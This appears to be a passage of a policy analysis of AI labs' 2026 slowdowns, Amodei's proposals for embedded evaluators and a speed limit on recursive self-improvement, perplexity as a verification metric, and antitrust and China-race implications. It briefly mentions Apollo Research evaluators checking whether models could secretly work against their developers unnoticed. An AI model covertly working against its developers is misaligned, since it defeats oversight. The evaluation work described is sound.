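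It is hard to blame OpenAI's flat revenue in October and November on the weeks lost to the pause, because GPT-6.2 was also poorly received. The pause might have made that model worse by disrupting its training, or better by giving researchers time to fix problems, and nobody outside OpenAI can tell which.

It is too early to say how far the delay has set Anthropic back, but any loss should show up in the models of 2027. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Amodei's essay called six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If the gap between two developers is three months, six weeks is nearly half of it.

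By its own account, Google made the important decisions about its four releases that autumn in the spring, before any of these pauses, which suggests it was not trying to exploit its rivals' restraint. Its conduct while Anthropic waits until January will be better evidence of whether evenly matched rivals slow down together, as they can in Fudenberg and Koh's model. So far the signs are not encouraging. Logan Kilpatrick of Google said in September that the company was "seeing all these early signs of recursive self-improvement". Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) set this remark beside Amodei's call for a speed limit.

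### Amodei's three steps and the replies

The open letter *Pacing the Frontier* appeared in July 2026. Amodei followed in September with an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed three steps. First, developers would let independent evaluators work inside the company with the same access as employees. Second, industry and democratic governments would together control the pace of AI. Third, the United States would seek cooperation with China on safety while continuing to restrict chip exports. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else.

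Altman replied that he agreed on the need to pace frontier development and that OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators. Mark Zuckerberg suggested that the industry didn't need to slow down together, and pointed to Meta's delay of its Muse model as an example of a company acting alone. *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* (Cheng, 2026) called the agreement between the leading laboratories a rare moment but noted that other pressures still favored speed.

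Altman's quick reply fits what Amodei calls a "Race to the Top", in which competition makes companies more careful. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, gives hiring as an example. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies take much more interest in the practice after a few recruits have done so. He admits that this works best for the leading company, and that staying in the lead also speeds up the whole field. The theory is convenient for a company that wants to be both careful and first, and the evidence for the hiring effect is Amodei's own recollection. Still, a rival's example can raise standards in this way.

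OpenAI's version of the commitment was weaker than Altman's promise. On November 16 it signed agreements with four respected outside groups, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months to examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but it can't ask for a finding to be removed just because it is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

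In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of evaluators but argued that they have less access than an employee. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention Altman's earlier pledge. Mowshowitz hopes the programme is a first stage, which is possible, since OpenAI calls it a pilot.

Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed that accord with President Trump on September 29. It calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee responsible for safety. No court can enforce it, and it sets no limit on speed. It may be most useful as a common list of things for outsiders to ask the companies about. Amodei welcomed it but warned that one company breaking its promises could endanger the public, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση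 μοντέλων* (2026).

### The proposals of November 30

In his second essay, which appeared with the news of Anthropic's delay, Amodei asks Congress to make voluntary steps legally required. He wants developers to assess a model's risks before training it or using it internally, and he wants government agencies or licensed testers to examine the model. He would also require embedded evaluators. The government could block a model's training or use if its abilities passed certain limits without matching progress on safety.

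His most unusual idea is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. A developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build later ones. Without a wait, each better model could produce its successor sooner than the last one did. A 60-day wait would limit a developer to at most about six generations a year, however quickly its models worked. Anthropic has adopted a voluntary wait of 14 days, which would allow about 26. The shorter wait gives researchers some time to study a model, but it would restrain a runaway process much less.

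Hours later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI should exceed human abilities. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each threshold, and the limits could rise as safety methods improved. They argued that common standards would keep careful companies from falling behind. The proposal does not specify who would enforce the limits or what governments would do, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

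Some critics think these plans do too little. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reported that Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, and Senator Bernie Sanders want to ban AI that is too powerful for people to control. Amodei thinks a full stop is neither possible nor desirable. By contrast, Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, complained that incumbents would write rules suited to companies with many lawyers and shut out everyone else. He also objected that Amodei writes at length about making AI trustworthy without discussing the officials who would have the power to stop it.

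Le Pogam has a point that regulation could serve Anthropic's interests, since the company is large enough to bear the cost. But a company that only wanted to be careful would also ask for rules that bound its rivals, so Anthropic's interest in regulation doesn't show that Amodei is insincere.

### How a developer could tell that its rivals had slowed

OpenAI complained in November that it had to make choices about safety without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. A pause in training is almost impossible to detect from outside, because a rival can see that no new model has appeared but not whether the chips are idle, serving customers or training a model in secret.

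OpenAI's proposed measure of progress is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. A model that always gives the correct next piece a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, and one that always gives it one in two has a perplexity of 2, so lower is better. OpenAI has published how its models' perplexity has changed over time, even though this could help competitors.

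Perplexity would be hard to use in an agreement. A model scores better on predictable text than on difficult text, so two laboratories that test on different material will get scores that can't be compared. OpenAI's figures come from its own internal code, which outsiders can't check. Perplexity also doesn't capture improvements that come from letting a model reason step by step, as OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges. Since much recent progress has come from training models to reason, a company could stay within a limit on perplexity and still make its models more capable. For this reason, OpenAI suggests combining perplexity with other tests.

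Embedded evaluators, which Fudenberg and Koh also recommend, could do better, because they can look at training records and internal use. But Apollo's team is there to assess particular risks, not to certify that OpenAI has slowed down. An agreement on pace would need evaluators with similar access at every important developer, and they would need permission to tell the other developers when one broke the agreement.

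### When an agreement to slow down is illegal

American competition law makes it risky for AI companies to agree on a slower pace, even if they could trust each other. The Sherman Act prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts usually condemn agreements to limit output without weighing their benefits. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google privately agreed that none would release a new model before June, a court could treat that as an agreement to limit output.

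Antitrust law might not excuse AI developers who agree to limit competition for the sake of safety. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a rule by a society of professional engineers that stopped members from competing on price. The society had argued that price competition would lead to careless and dangerous work, but the Court held that a defendant can't justify a restraint by arguing that competition itself is harmful. Developers who said that the AI race was too dangerous would be making a similar argument.

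Agreements between competitors are legally suspect for a reason. In 1969 the American government sued the largest carmakers, alleging that they had conspired to slow the development of pollution controls through a programme they presented as joint research against smog. The carmakers settled without admitting guilt. An agreement to limit the pace of AI development could likewise protect the signatories' profits from a faster newcomer, or give them all an excuse to put off expensive safety work.

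A developer can still lawfully slow down on its own, as OpenAI and Anthropic did. Companies can also lobby together for a law. They can generally share safety research or help write technical standards, provided they don't use this work to coordinate prices or release dates. Saying publicly "we will slow down if you do" is riskier, because regulators may treat it as an invitation to collude.

White House approval would not by itself make a pact legal. In 1940 the Supreme Court held that oil companies could not defend a scheme to raise prices by showing that officials had known about it and tacitly approved. Congress would have to require the slowdown or exempt it from antitrust law, or the companies would have to use an existing procedure, such as the Defense Production Act's protection for certain agreements made under government supervision. Amodei's turn from voluntary steps to legislation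 would therefore solve the legal problem as well as the problem of companies that refuse to join.

### What a slower pace would mean for the race with China

A U.S. law would not bind DeepSeek or Alibaba. Trump has argued for lighter rules because of the danger that China will catch up, and Amodei accepts part of that argument. He estimates that American developers are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones.

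By a rough estimate, a speed limit could use up that lead in one to three years. If American companies produce two new generations of models a year and lose the full 60 to 90 days on each, they would lose four to six months of the lead every year. This estimate is probably too pessimistic. Other research would continue during the wait, and Chinese developers might slow down too, since they learn partly from American models.

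Amodei's answer is to lengthen America's lead by slowing China. He wants Congress to pass three bills on exports of chips and chipmaking equipment. He also wants it to stop Chinese companies from using foreign data centres remotely and to crack down on distillation, in which a developer trains its model on a rival's answers. He argues that a more secure lead would give American companies room to be careful. The measures would also protect Anthropic from cheaper Chinese competitors, so the company would have reason to support these measures even if it had no plans to slow down.

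Export controls might also make the third step of his plan harder. China has less reason to accept limits on its AI if it believes they are meant to keep it behind. The two governments agreed in September to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, so some cooperation is possible while the controls remain. But reporting an incident is a much smaller sacrifice for a country than giving up months of progress.
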